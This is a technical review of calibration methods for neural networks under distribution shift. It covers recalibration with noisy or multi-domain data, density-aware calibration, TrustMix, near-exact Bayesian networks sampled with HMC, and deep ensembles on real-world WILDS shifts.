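The simplest way to prepare for an unknown shift is to assume it will act like noise. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021) added Gaussian noise to the validation images at ten strengths, chosen so that accuracy fell in even steps to chance level. They fitted standard recalibration methods on these images and tested them on images altered in other ways, such as by rotation, blur and fog. On altered CIFAR-10 images, the mean ECE of a temperature-scaled ResNet50 fell from 0.176 to 0.083. On ImageNet, ECE with temperature scaling fell from 0.044 to 0.024 for one network, stayed at about 0.05 for another and rose from 0.045 to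 0.093 for a third.

A single temperature also has to be a compromise between clean and noisy images. In the two-class example, fitting to an equal mix of clean and shifted data gives a temperature of about 1.95. Confidence is then 0.82 on the clean half, where accuracy is 0.88, and 0.74 on the shifted half, where accuracy is 0.65. Tomani and colleagues likewise found that temperature scaling fitted to noisy data was about as badly calibrated on clean images as no recalibration. Isotonic regression replaces the confidence scores with a fitted step function that never decreases, so it can correct high and low scores by different amounts. In their tests, fitting it to noisy validation images improved its calibration on all 11 networks, with little loss on clean data.

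A second approach is to guess that the new data will resemble data from domains already seen. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) describe a diagnostic model used at 20 hospitals and about to be deployed at a 21st. A single temperature fitted on the pooled data can give good calibration on average but poor calibration at every hospital. Their method instead fits one temperature per hospital, then trains a linear regression to predict that temperature from the model's internal features for each scan. Each scan from the new hospital gets the temperature the regression predicts from its features.

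The method improved calibration most on microscope images of cells, where Yu and colleagues fitted it on four batches of experiments and tested it on 14 others. ECE for a ResNet-50 was 26.2% with raw probabilities, 13.8% with one temperature for the pooled data and 5.3% with the regression. ECE fell less on ImageNet-C, from 5.7% to 4.6%, and on landmark photographs, from 10.8% to 9.8%. They expect the method to work when the new domain is close to the known ones or a mixture of them. The ImageNet-C test largely meets that condition by design, because the unseen domains are other severities or types of the same family of corruptions.

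Users who already have unlabeled inputs from the new setting can reweight the validation data, as described earlier for covariate shift, and choose the temperature that minimizes

Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · NLLᵢ(T), with w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

In the street scenes from the first section, the share at night rose from half to nine in ten, so night scenes get a weight of 1.8 and day scenes 0.2. The weighted data match the new mix, but the estimate is noisier because 400 validation scenes now provide about as much information as 244 equally weighted ones.

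Reweighting the validation examples works only for pure covariate shift within the range of the old data. If the validation set has no night scenes, for example, there are none to give more weight. The method therefore doesn't work for most corruption benchmarks, where the clean set has no fogged or pixelated images.

### A separate temperature for each input

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, objected that noisy validation images and multiple domains both rest on strong assumptions about the shift. Their density-aware calibration uses only clean validation data and gives each input x its own temperature:

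S(x) = w₀ + Σₗ wₗ sₗ(x)

Here sₗ(x) is the distance in layer l from the input's features to those of its k-th nearest training example, with k between 10 and 200 depending on the dataset. The weights wₗ can't be negative, so a more isolated input never gets a lower temperature. The order of the classes stays the same, and users can apply any other recalibration method afterwards.

The method can learn from clean data because clean images vary in how typical they are. If the more isolated images are wrong more often than their confidence implies, the weights rise. The method relies on the same relation holding for images more isolated than any in the validation set.

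Adding density-aware calibration to temperature scaling lowered ECE, averaged over clean and corrupted ImageNet images, from 4.5% to 3.5% for a ResNet152 and from 7.2% to 4.4% for a network pretrained on a larger image collection. For a vision transformer, temperature scaling alone raised ECE from 3.8% to 4.2%, and the density-aware step brought it back to 3.8%. On CIFAR-100, adding the step lowered one network's ECE from 11.5% to 6.5% and left another's unchanged. Combining the step with a more flexible recalibration method raised the second network's ECE from 11.0% to 15.0%.

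Tomani and colleagues normalize the features before measuring distances. If this means scaling them to length one, no distance can exceed 2, so the temperature also has a maximum. Confidence would then still approach 1 for inputs far enough away, by the argument of Hein and colleagues.

### Eight tasks with real shifts

Most of these results come from experiments with artificial corruptions. Roschewitz and colleagues at Imperial College London tested recalibration on shifts that arise in practice, such as a new scanner or a different hospital.

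| Dataset | Task | Fitted on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | Animals, 17 classes | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
| Entity30 | Objects, 30 classes | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
| CameLyon | Tissue slides, 2 classes | Three hospitals | Two hospitals with different staining |
| CXR | Chest X-rays, disease or no finding | One collection | Another collection |
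| RETINA | Diabetic eye disease, 5 grades | One collection | Collections from other places and cameras |
| EMBED | Breast density, 4 classes | One mammography scanner | Five other scanners and another image type |
| iCam | Wildlife cameras, 182 classes | One set of locations | New locations |
| DomainNet | Objects, 345 classes | Photographs | Clip art, sketches, paintings and other drawings |

They trained 420 models, some from random weights with six architectures and others from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad image collections. The five training objectives included some that discourage high confidence. They then applied ten variants of post-hoc recalibration and compared ECE and Brier scores on the original and shifted data.

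For single models, adding a small set of unrelated images to the calibration data helped most. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, which have nothing to do with tumors or wildlife, and gave each one a label that spread the probability equally over all classes. An earlier method, energy-based scaling, also used such images. When the researchers used them with the older methods too, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as energy-based scaling. Once they accounted for the extra images, they found no significant difference between the recalibration methods.

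The best number of texture images varied by dataset, but using about 10% as many texture images as clean calibration images gave a good balance for most methods and tasks.

Pictures of textures improve an X-ray classifier's calibration, probably because their equal-probability labels raise the fitted temperature. Shifts mostly cause overconfidence, so a higher temperature usually helps. In the two-class example, adding unrelated images with a margin of 2, equal in number to 10% of the clean set, raises the temperature from 1.5 to about 1.64. Confidence on the shifted data falls from 0.79 to 0.77, closer to the true accuracy of 65%. On clean data it falls from 0.88 to 0.86, which is slightly too low.

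The study also found this trade-off on real data. On five of the eight datasets, better calibration under shift came with worse calibration on the original distribution, sometimes much worse for methods that used unrelated images. A hospital that expects its scanners to stay the same for years has little reason to accept this trade-off.

Density-aware calibration, which had worked well on synthetic corruptions, gave mixed results. It helped substantially on mammograms from new scanners, made little difference on Living17, Entity30 and the chest X-rays, and made calibration worse on tissue slides with some recalibration methods. This is the clearest sign in the study that methods that work on blurred and noisy test images don't reliably work on real shifts.

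After recalibration, no training objective consistently beat the standard one. Without recalibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularization gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets, and halved ECE on Living17 and Entity30. Neither did this consistently alone. Label smoothing trains on targets slightly below 1 for the correct class, and entropy regularization penalizes concentrated predictions.

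Models fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, with every recalibration method tested. A separate comparison of model sizes indicated that the gain came from pretraining, not from the larger networks. Recalibration was still worthwhile, and temperature scaling with unrelated images gave the best balance between calibration on original and shifted data in six of the eight tasks.

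The advice is different for ensembles. Roschewitz and colleagues found that, in ensembles of three models, temperature scaling each member before averaging gave lower ECE under shift than scaling the average. On the original data, scaling the average gave better results for five datasets. Plausibly, averaging calibrated members lowers confidence wherever they disagree, which leaves the ensemble somewhat underconfident on familiar data. Scaling the average removes this underconfidence, but the lower confidence is useful after a shift. Adding unrelated images often made ensembles worse, perhaps because it reduced confidence that was already low enough. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with ordinary temperature scaling for each member and no unrelated images.

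### Clouds over satellite images

Pretraining does not guarantee reliable uncertainty estimates under shift, as the 2026 satellite study *Beyond Accuracy* found. It trained simple linear classifiers for four land-use and scene datasets on top of 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into features, with the encoders' weights fixed. It fitted each temperature on 400 clean images and covered the test images with synthetic clouds at five severities.

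At the middle severity, mean accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34. Temperature scaling left mean ECE at about 0.40 for the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and raised it from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose encoders. It had so little effect because ECE on the clean data was already below 0.04. There was almost no overconfidence to correct, so the fitted temperatures were probably close to 1.

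Ensembles of five linear classifiers helped only partly. With one encoder, Prithvi, an ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at the middle severity but raised it by 0.027 at the highest. All five members used the same fixed features, so differences between their predictions could not reflect uncertainty about what the encoder had extracted from a cloudy image. The last-layer methods in the 2019 benchmark had the same weakness.

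The team also replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process. Under heavy cloud, this roughly halved the signed error (mean confidence minus accuracy) and left accuracy about the same. But on clean images it tripled ECE, from 0.036 to 0.108. The Gaussian process was also harder to train. The first version gave unstable fits for several encoders, so the team had to switch to a simpler linear form and tune it further.

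The study's results suggest a problem for any method that relies on distance between features. Corrupting the images changed the satellite encoders' features relatively little. Their similarity before and after corruption was about 0.82, compared with 0.61 for the general-purpose encoders, on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement of features. Yet the satellite encoders lost as much information about the task and gave more wrong answers at high confidence. If features barely change when an image becomes unreadable, a distance measured in those features will understate the shift. The evidence is correlational, and one encoder, Panopticon, is an exception. Its features also changed little, but it was the least overconfident of all.

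Discarding the least confident predictions did not solve the problem either. Dropping the lowest-confidence 10% raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank toward zero as the corruption grew.

### TrustMix: choosing what to predict far from the data

A measure of distance can show that an input is unusual, but it doesn't determine what probabilities the network should give. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, November 2026) proposes that the user make this choice by specifying a fallback prediction. The method moves from the network's own prediction toward the fallback as the input gets further from the training data.

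Distance here is the Mahalanobis distance D(x), which measures how far an input's features lie from the training average relative to the spread of the training features in each direction. A small auxiliary network g turns it into a trust weight between 0 and 1:

t(x) = sigmoid(−g(D(x)))

The design of g ensures that trust never rises with distance and tends to zero as distance grows without limit. For classification, the method mixes logits:

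μ(x) = t(x) · (αf(x) + β) + (1 − t(x)) · μ₀

where f(x) is the network's logits, α and β rescale and shift them, and μ₀ is the average of the network's logits over the training data. The method also computes a variance for each logit and shrinks uncertain logits before the softmax. Very far from the data the output no longer depends on the network's prediction for that input, which removes the runaway confidence of Hein and colleagues' theorem as long as D(x) keeps growing.

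Ziomek and colleagues fitted everything on clean validation data and tested it at the highest corruption severity, with three random seeds. ECE on the corrupted images was as follows for five of their networks:

| Data and network | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Density-aware | TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.253 | 0.181 | 0.171 | 0.164 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.288 | 0.225 | 0.273 | 0.192 |
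| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 0.332 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.173 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.074 | 0.021 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 0.040 | 0.183 | 0.132 | 0.069 |

TrustMix beat temperature scaling on all five datasets, but its ECE on the CIFAR datasets was still poor, at 0.16 to 0.19. Several of its leads over other methods on the CIFAR datasets are within the margin of error.

On ImageNet, the uncalibrated networks did well under shift, and temperature scaling more than tripled their ECE. This matches the earlier example of a network that is underconfident on clean data. Ziomek and colleagues write that TrustMix had the lowest or statistically tied ECE in every setting, but in their results the uncalibrated ResNet152 had a clearly lower ECE than TrustMix, 0.040 against 0.069. On clean images, however, the uncalibrated network did much worse, with an ECE of 0.132 against TrustMix's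 0.017.

TrustMix did not make predictions more informative overall. For ResNet152 on corrupted inputs, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 3.67 with TrustMix, 3.61 with temperature scaling and 3.49 with neither.

The gains were larger in regression, where the network predicts a number and a margin of error. On corrupted photographs of faces, median NLL fell from 8.36 to 1.57. A simpler method that widened the margin of error in proportion to the same distance got 2.12, so most of the improvement came from using distance at all. On weather data from new places and seasons, TrustMix had a slightly better NLL than rescaled dropout (0.24 against 0.26), but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time, compared with 93% for rescaled dropout.

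Like density-aware calibration, TrustMix depends on unusual examples within ordinary data. When Ziomek and colleagues removed the most distant examples from the validation set, performance under shift typically dropped much more than when they removed the same number at random. Distance also predicted errors better on some tasks than on others. Its rank correlation with the network's NLL was between 0.32 and 0.40 for the image classifiers they checked, but below 0.1 for predicting a ship's engine power and for scoring restaurant reviews with a model trained on Amazon reviews.

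## Bayesian networks with near-exact inference on corrupted images

TrustMix and the other recalibration methods correct a network's outputs. A Bayesian model average should need less correction because it accounts for disagreement between different settings of the network's weights. In the 2019 benchmark, rough approximations to this average, such as dropout, lowered calibration error on corrupted photographs, so a more exact approximation should lower it further.

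In 2021, two studies led by Pavel Izmailov tested that expectation. Near-exact Bayesian networks were more accurate than ordinary networks on clean images, but often less accurate than a single ordinary network on corrupted ones. The second study traced much of the loss in accuracy to the prior.

### Sampling the posterior

Both studies used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), one of a family of sampling methods that *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) calls the gold standard for Bayesian inference. HMC treats the network's weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose valleys are the more probable weight settings. It gives the ball a random push, simulates its frictionless path for a fixed time, and proposes the end point as the next sample. The simulation is slightly inaccurate, so HMC accepts or rejects each proposal with a probability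 that corrects for the error. Over a long enough run, the samples visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Averaging the sampled networks' predictions approximates the Bayesian model average.

Each small step along the path requires a pass through the whole training set. A small network for handwritten digits needed about 10,000 steps for each of 100 samples, or about a million passes, compared with 100 passes for ordinary training. The larger of the two studies ran on 512 TPUs, Google's AI chips, and used the equivalent of more than 60 million passes.

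### Better on clean images, worse on corrupted ones

That larger study, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021), applied HMC to a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. On clean test images, the HMC network was right 89.6% of the time and the ordinary network 83.4%. On the most heavily pixelated images, which people can still recognize, the HMC network was right 44% of the time and the ordinary network 69%. *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (Wang and Aitchison, 2022) reused the same HMC samples and found them less accurate than a deep ensemble at every severity of corruption.

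The second study, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), used smaller networks and more kinds of shift. For a fully connected network on MNIST digits, it reports these accuracies:

| Test images | Ordinary network | Variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
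| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

Some of the gaps were wider with a convolutional network on the same digits. On brightened and foggy digits, one HMC version did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy. The HMC networks did relatively well when the digits were only rotated, sheared, rescaled or moved.

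Izmailov and colleagues also tested the digit networks on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Among the convolutional networks, HMC was nearly 20 points less accurate than both the ordinary network and the ensemble, but among the fully connected networks all three scored about the same. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs from another collection, HMC did better than the ordinary network but clearly worse than the ensemble.

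All these figures are accuracies, so they don't show whether HMC's probabilities were miscalibrated. The calibration results are more mixed. For the smaller CIFAR-10 network, HMC had better ECE and log-likelihood on average than the ordinary network, but under heavy corruption it was much worse than the ensemble on both measures. On the most severe impulse noise and pixelation, it was also worse than the ordinary network on both. For the ResNet, HMC's average log-likelihood at the highest severity was slightly worse than the ordinary network's.

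HMC did better at detecting images from outside the known classes. When Wang and Aitchison mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with images of house numbers and used confidence to tell them apart, AUROC was 0.874 for HMC and 0.788 for the ensemble. With CIFAR-100 photographs instead of house numbers, the scores were 0.851 and 0.830. HMC's uncertainty is therefore useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, even where its predictions on corrupted images are poor.

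### Why black pixels cause errors

The corner pixels of MNIST images are black, with intensity zero, in every training image. Each unit in the first layer of a fully connected network computes

z = ReLU(Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b)

where xᵢ is the intensity of pixel i, wᵢ its weight and b a constant. If pixel k is always zero in training, wₖ is always multiplied by zero and never affects a prediction. The training data are then equally probable under every value of wₖ. Since the posterior is proportional to that probability times the prior, the posterior of wₖ is exactly its prior, as long as the prior treats wₖ as independent of the other weights.

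HMC samples therefore contain a random value for the weight wₖ, usually drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. Ordinary training includes a penalty on large weights, and because the training data don't affect wₖ, the penalty shrinks it to zero. Without a penalty, wₖ would stay at its starting value, which is typically small. Izmailov and colleagues found that ordinary networks trained without the penalty were still fairly robust, and that larger starting weights made them less robust to most corruptions.

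The difference appears only when a corruption brightens the black pixels. Suppose it raises 100 of them to intensity 1, and each weight has standard deviation σ. The unit's input then changes by the sum of 100 independent random weights, which has a standard deviation of √100 · σ = 10σ. Izmailov and colleagues used a prior variance of 0.01 on MNIST, so σ is 0.1 and the change has a standard deviation of 1. The input would not change in an ordinary network whose weights for these pixels are zero.

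In Bayesian linear regression, averaging over many sampled models cancels this noise, because it is positive as often as negative. The average prediction is the same as the ordinary one and only the spread grows, which is desirable far from the data. A ReLU breaks this symmetry by setting negative values to 0, so the noise no longer averages out. A unit whose input should be 0 outputs 0 without noise, but with noise of standard deviation 1 its average output is about 0.4, and later layers process that error further.

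Izmailov and colleagues proved, under some technical conditions, that when some pixels are very bright, the class a sampled network predicts depends only on its weights and not on the rest of the image. Averaging such networks therefore gives the same answer for every digit.

### From black pixels to any fixed pattern

Few datasets have pixels that never change, but the argument extends to any linear relation that holds throughout the training data. Take two neighboring pixels with intensities a and b that are equal in every training image. Their joint contribution to a unit is

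w₁a + w₂b = (w₁ + w₂)(a + b)/2 + (w₁ − w₂)(a − b)/2

The two pixels a and b are always equal in training, so the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior distribution. When noise makes the pixels unequal, that difference affects the network's output. Neighboring pixels in photographs are usually nearly equal, so the posterior stays close to the prior along many such directions in weight space.

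Convolutional layers apply the same small filter to every patch of an image, so the relations that matter are those between pixels within a patch. Moving a digit sideways does little harm because the patches look the same as before. Random noise changes each pixel independently, which breaks these relations.

Izmailov and colleagues tested the mechanism directly. In directions where the MNIST training images hardly vary, the HMC network's weights followed the prior almost exactly, while the ordinary network's weights were near zero. Adding noise only along the 50 lowest-variance directions hurt the HMC network and barely affected the ordinary one. The two networks were about equally robust to noise along the 50 highest-variance directions.

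Smaller training sets leave more directions unconstrained, so HMC should also perform poorly with few examples, even on clean images. With 50 training digits, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training. With 1,000 digits, both reached about 90%.

### Priors that suppress unseen directions

The remedy in the second study, a prior named EmpCov, gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs vary little:

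p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale, and ε is a small positive number. A pixel that is always black has no variance, so its weight gets a prior variance of only ε. If ε is a ten-thousandth of σ², the noise in the 100-pixel example falls from 10σ to 0.1σ.

For the convolutional digit network, EmpCov raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. On CIFAR-10, it was the only HMC version whose ECE and log-likelihood consistently matched the ensemble's, so here a better prior improved calibration as well as accuracy. EmpCov still did worse than the ordinary network on images with altered contrast.

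EmpCov didn't fix the convolutional network's failure on foggy and brightened digits, which has a different cause. Adding a constant c to every pixel shifts a filter's output by c times the sum of the filter's weights. If the shift is large and negative, the ReLU outputs zero everywhere and the network loses the filter's information. A second prior, which favors filters whose weights sum to nearly zero, greatly improved accuracy on these two corruptions but didn't help with Gaussian noise.

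Each of these priors is based on a guess about which features will matter. EmpCov assumes that directions with little variance carry little information. If digits are written on varied wallpaper, most of the variance comes from the wallpaper, so the prior would favor weights that respond to it. In a test where ten extra pixels revealed the class during training but not afterwards, EmpCov lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%. Wang and Aitchison point out that an older statistical method, the Zellner g-prior, does the opposite, enlarging the weights in low-variance directions. They suspect this suits data whose informative features have very different scales.

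Another option is to change the inputs to each layer and leave the sampled weights alone. Wang and Aitchison's method, ShiftMatch, takes a batch of corrupted images and adjusts each layer's features to match the means and spatial correlations of the training images' features. At the highest severity on CIFAR-10, it raised HMC's accuracy by 24.6 points and an ensemble's by 12.4, leaving the two about equal. This fits the explanation above, since the same weights work well once the inputs no longer vary in unfamiliar directions. However, the comparison with the unadjusted methods isn't quite fair, because ShiftMatch needs a batch of similarly corrupted images and the others process each image separately.

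### Why cruder approximations escape

Each member of a deep ensemble is trained in the ordinary way, so its weights for the black pixels are small. Dropout uses one such network, and the parts left on in each pass are just as insensitive to those pixels. These methods are robust here because they don't represent uncertainty that the true posterior contains.

Variational inference is a partial exception. Its usual form treats the weights as independent, so it can't represent that the data fix the sum of two weights but not their difference. Suppose the data narrow the spread of the sum to a tenth of its prior value and leave the spread of the difference unchanged. The best approximation with independent weights narrows both to about 0.14 of their prior values. The difference then varies far less than it should, which happens to protect the network when the two pixels become unequal.

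For a pixel that is always black, variational inference reproduces the prior just as HMC does, even though it gives each weight an independent spread. Its accuracy under Gaussian noise is 62.5%, between HMC's 43.2% and the ordinary network's 70.6%, which is consistent with it sharing only part of HMC's problem. A more flexible version that could represent dependencies between weights would have the same problem as HMC.

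### Had the chains converged?

One objection is that the HMC samples may not represent the posterior. A neural network's posterior has many separate peaks, and a chain can miss some of them or spend too long in others. The user who started *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a thread on a forum for the statistical software Stan, expressed surprise that HMC could work on networks this large.

The standard convergence check, R-hat, compares the variance across several chains with the variance within each one. Values near 1 mean the chains agree. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* reports values below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10. R-hat was also low for most individual weights but very large for some, so the chains were not all sampling the same distribution over weights. Even if their predictions agree, the chains could all be oversampling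 narrow peaks whose networks generalize poorly.

Drawing more samples changed little in the second study. Accuracy on digits under impulse noise was 90.7% with 100 samples and 91.3% with 1,200, and accuracy with the added stripe, the slowest case, rose from 34.8% to 38.0%. These results rule out a simple shortage of samples, but they can't reveal peaks that a chain never visits. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) note in *Position* that limited computing power restricted the first study to a few chains, and that later work emphasizes running many in parallel much more.

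Convergence remains hard to establish even on small networks. In *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026), four chains of a newer sampler agreed closely (R-hat at or below 1.04) but moved too slowly for the paper to claim full convergence. A self-tuning form of HMC did converge on the same networks. The paper also cites an earlier finding that chains can predict accurately without converging.

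Imperfect sampling could well have changed the size of the 25-point gap on pixelated images. It can't explain the black-pixel result, which is proved for the exact posterior, so even a perfect sampler would draw the weights on those pixels from the prior.

Bayesian averaging can do worse than ordinary training because its guarantee of the best predictions on average assumes that the prior describes the world correctly. A prior that gives corner pixels random weights implies that those pixels probably matter, in some unknown way. If that were true, HMC's predictions would be appropriate, and the ordinary network's predictions would suffer from ignoring the pixels. The assumption is false for handwritten digits, but the training images provide no evidence against it. Even a correct posterior therefore retains it, and predictions on images unlike the training data are poor as a result.

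### Small networks and unaltered training images

The small size of the networks is a more practical limit. The second study's convolutional network had only five layers, because HMC took hours even at that size. It failed in a similar pattern to the 20-layer ResNet, with noise and blur doing the most harm, but both networks are far smaller than current image models.

Neither study used data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. Copies aren't independent observations, so they don't fit easily into Bayes' rule. The ordinary networks were also trained without augmentation, which made the comparison fair but made both kinds of network perform worse. Augmentation could narrow the gap between them, though these experiments don't show by how much. Copies with shifted borders or added noise would constrain some of the weights that the original images leave unconstrained.

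*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) found that careful posterior sampling gave systematically worse predictions than simpler methods. Predictions seemed to improve with a "cold" posterior, which is raised to the power 1/T, with T below 1, to concentrate it on the most probable weights. Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of that improvement to interactions with data augmentation and the choice of likelihood, rather than to a flawed posterior.

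Cooling should also reduce the black-pixel noise, because at T = 0.01 the standard deviation of an unconstrained weight falls tenfold. At that temperature, Izmailov and colleagues found gains on some noise corruptions but little improvement across the full set of corruptions. Cooling also clearly hurt performance on clean CIFAR-10 images.

### Newer samplers and input-dependent priors

Sampling takes much less computation than it did in 2021. Sommer and Rügamer argue that, from a good starting point, it now takes about as long as ordinary training. In their collected results, sampling an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 gave a negative log-likelihood of 0.26, against 0.30 for a deep ensemble. For a network with 73 million weights, sampling gave 0.005 on a measure of calibration error, against 0.014 for averaging the weights from an ordinary training run.

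They also defend the plain Gaussian prior, citing its strong results and evidence that it usefully restrains very large networks. But none of the comparisons in their summary involves corrupted images, and faster sampling alone does not address the black-pixel argument.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) instead changes the prior so that it depends on the new input. In a standard Bayesian network, the posterior over weights is the same whatever that input is. With two classes, the new prior multiplies the plausibility of a weight setting by p(1 − p) for each training input and for the new one, where p is the probability that the setting gives to the first class. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9, so it favors uncertain predictions. The training labels counteract this effect on familiar inputs but not on an unfamiliar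 new input, where weight settings that give confident predictions become less plausible.

Slavutsky and Blei's method had the best accuracy on three kinds of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ahead of SNGP and two other distance-based methods. The test was mild because a tenth of the training images were already corrupted and the comparison included no deep ensemble. The lowest calibration error they highlight comes from a synthetic example with one input variable. The method applies the new prior only to the final layer, so it shares the weakness of the last-layer methods in the 2019 benchmark.

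## Deep ensembles and Bayesian approximations on real-world shifts

Near-exact Bayesian networks did worse than deep ensembles on most corrupted images. On data from real applications, ensembles made image classifiers much less overconfident but barely helped a fine-tuned language model.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

Suppose an ensemble averages five networks that each give 90% to one of two classes:

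| Members choosing A and B | Ensemble's probability for A |
|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 0.90 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.74 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.58 |

The last figure is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1) / 5. An ensemble is as confident as its average member when all members choose the same class, and less confident when they disagree about the top class.

A deep ensemble helps under shift if its networks disagree more on inputs they get wrong. But the networks share their training data and architecture, so they can also make the same mistakes. If every training photo of a deer shows a forest, all the networks may learn to treat trees as a sign of deer. The ensemble would then label a photo of a fox in a forest as a deer with, say, 90% confidence, and adding more networks trained the same way wouldn't help.

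### Six tasks from real applications

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens on six of the ten datasets in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts.

| Dataset | Task | Network | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animals in camera-trap photos, 182 classes | ResNet-50 | New camera locations |
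| FMoW | Building and land use in satellite images, 62 classes | DenseNet-121 | Other years, scored on the worst of five world regions |
| RxRx1 | Genetic treatment of cells in microscope images, 1,139 classes | ResNet-50 | New experimental batches |
| PovertyMap | Wealth of African areas from satellite images, a number | ResNet-18 | Scored on urban or rural areas, whichever is worse |
| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | DistilBERT | Scored on the worst demographic group |
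| Amazon | Star rating of a product review, 5 classes | DistilBERT | New reviewers |

DistilBERT is a small pretrained language model. The team trained the poverty networks from random weights and fine-tuned pretrained networks for the other five tasks.

The study compared an ordinary network with ensembles of about five networks, Monte Carlo dropout, SNGP and several kinds of variational inference. It also included two methods that build a bell-shaped distribution over the weights around one trained network. The Laplace approximation derives this distribution from the curvature of the training objective, in this case for the last layer only. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) saves the weights repeatedly late in training and fits the distribution to those snapshots. Laplace and SWAG require at most 1.5 times as much training as one network, compared with five times for an ensemble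 of five. The study also included ensembles of the Bayesian networks.

ECE doesn't show whether a network is too confident or not confident enough, so the team removed the absolute value:

signed ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · (accₘ − confₘ)

The signed calibration error equals overall accuracy minus mean confidence, regardless of how the predictions are binned, so it is negative when a network is overconfident and positive when it is underconfident. A network that is overconfident on half its inputs and equally underconfident on the rest would score zero, but in practice the signed and ordinary calibration errors almost always had nearly the same magnitude. For the poverty task, the team used the share of true values that fell inside the network's intervals minus the share that should have, averaged over ten interval widths.

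### Large gains on images

The signed errors on the shifted data were as follows:

| Method | Wildlife | Satellite | Cells | Poverty | Comments | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | −0.140 | −0.526 | −0.262 | −0.382 | −0.353 | −0.067 |
| Deep ensemble | −0.015 | −0.271 | −0.061 | −0.283 | −0.349 | −0.058 |
| Dropout | −0.138 | −0.520 | −0.288 | −0.316 | −0.417 | −0.019 |
| SWAG | −0.117 | −0.500 | −0.301 | −0.386 | −0.184 | +0.031 |
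| Laplace | −0.052 | −0.590 | −0.099 | −0.387 | −0.347 | −0.067 |
| Variational inference | −0.093 | −0.448 | −0.045 | −0.333 | −0.361 | −0.154 |

On wildlife photos, the ordinary network had 71% accuracy and 85% mean confidence, while the ensemble had 75% accuracy and 77% mean confidence. The ensemble therefore reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 14 percentage points to 2, and about two thirds of that reduction came from lower confidence, the rest from higher accuracy. The ensemble also raised accuracy from 31% to 34% on satellite images from the worst region and from 8% to 12% on cell images.

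The ensemble was still far from calibrated in that satellite region, where its mean confidence was 61%. It was also overconfident on the poverty task, partly because the team fixed each network's predicted standard deviation at 0.1, the value an ordinary network reached in training, so only disagreement between members could widen the intervals. Typical errors on the shifted images were about 0.5.

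Ensembles of Bayesian networks were usually a little better still, but some became underconfident. On wildlife photos, the signed error of an ensemble of Laplace networks went from −0.052 to +0.046. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of SWAG networks was underconfident by 8 to 12 points on clean images and at every corruption severity tested.

The convolutional networks normalized their features with the statistics of the current test batch instead of those stored during training, which many deployed systems don't do. On tissue slides, a seventh dataset, this change alone removed the accuracy gap between familiar and shifted data. The results may therefore not carry over to a system that handles one image at a time.

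### No stable order among the Bayesian methods

Laplace was the best calibrated single-network method on wildlife photos and the worst in the satellite region, where its accuracy was 21%. SWAG reduced overconfidence on wildlife photos but increased it on cells. Dropout barely changed calibration on wildlife and satellite images. Of the six methods in the table, it was the best calibrated on reviews and the worst on comments.

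Low calibration error sometimes came with nearly useless predictions. On the cell data, variational inference had the smallest signed calibration error in the table, but its accuracy was 4%, half that of the ordinary network. Laplace's accuracy was only 1% with the standard ten sampled networks and 6% with a hundred.

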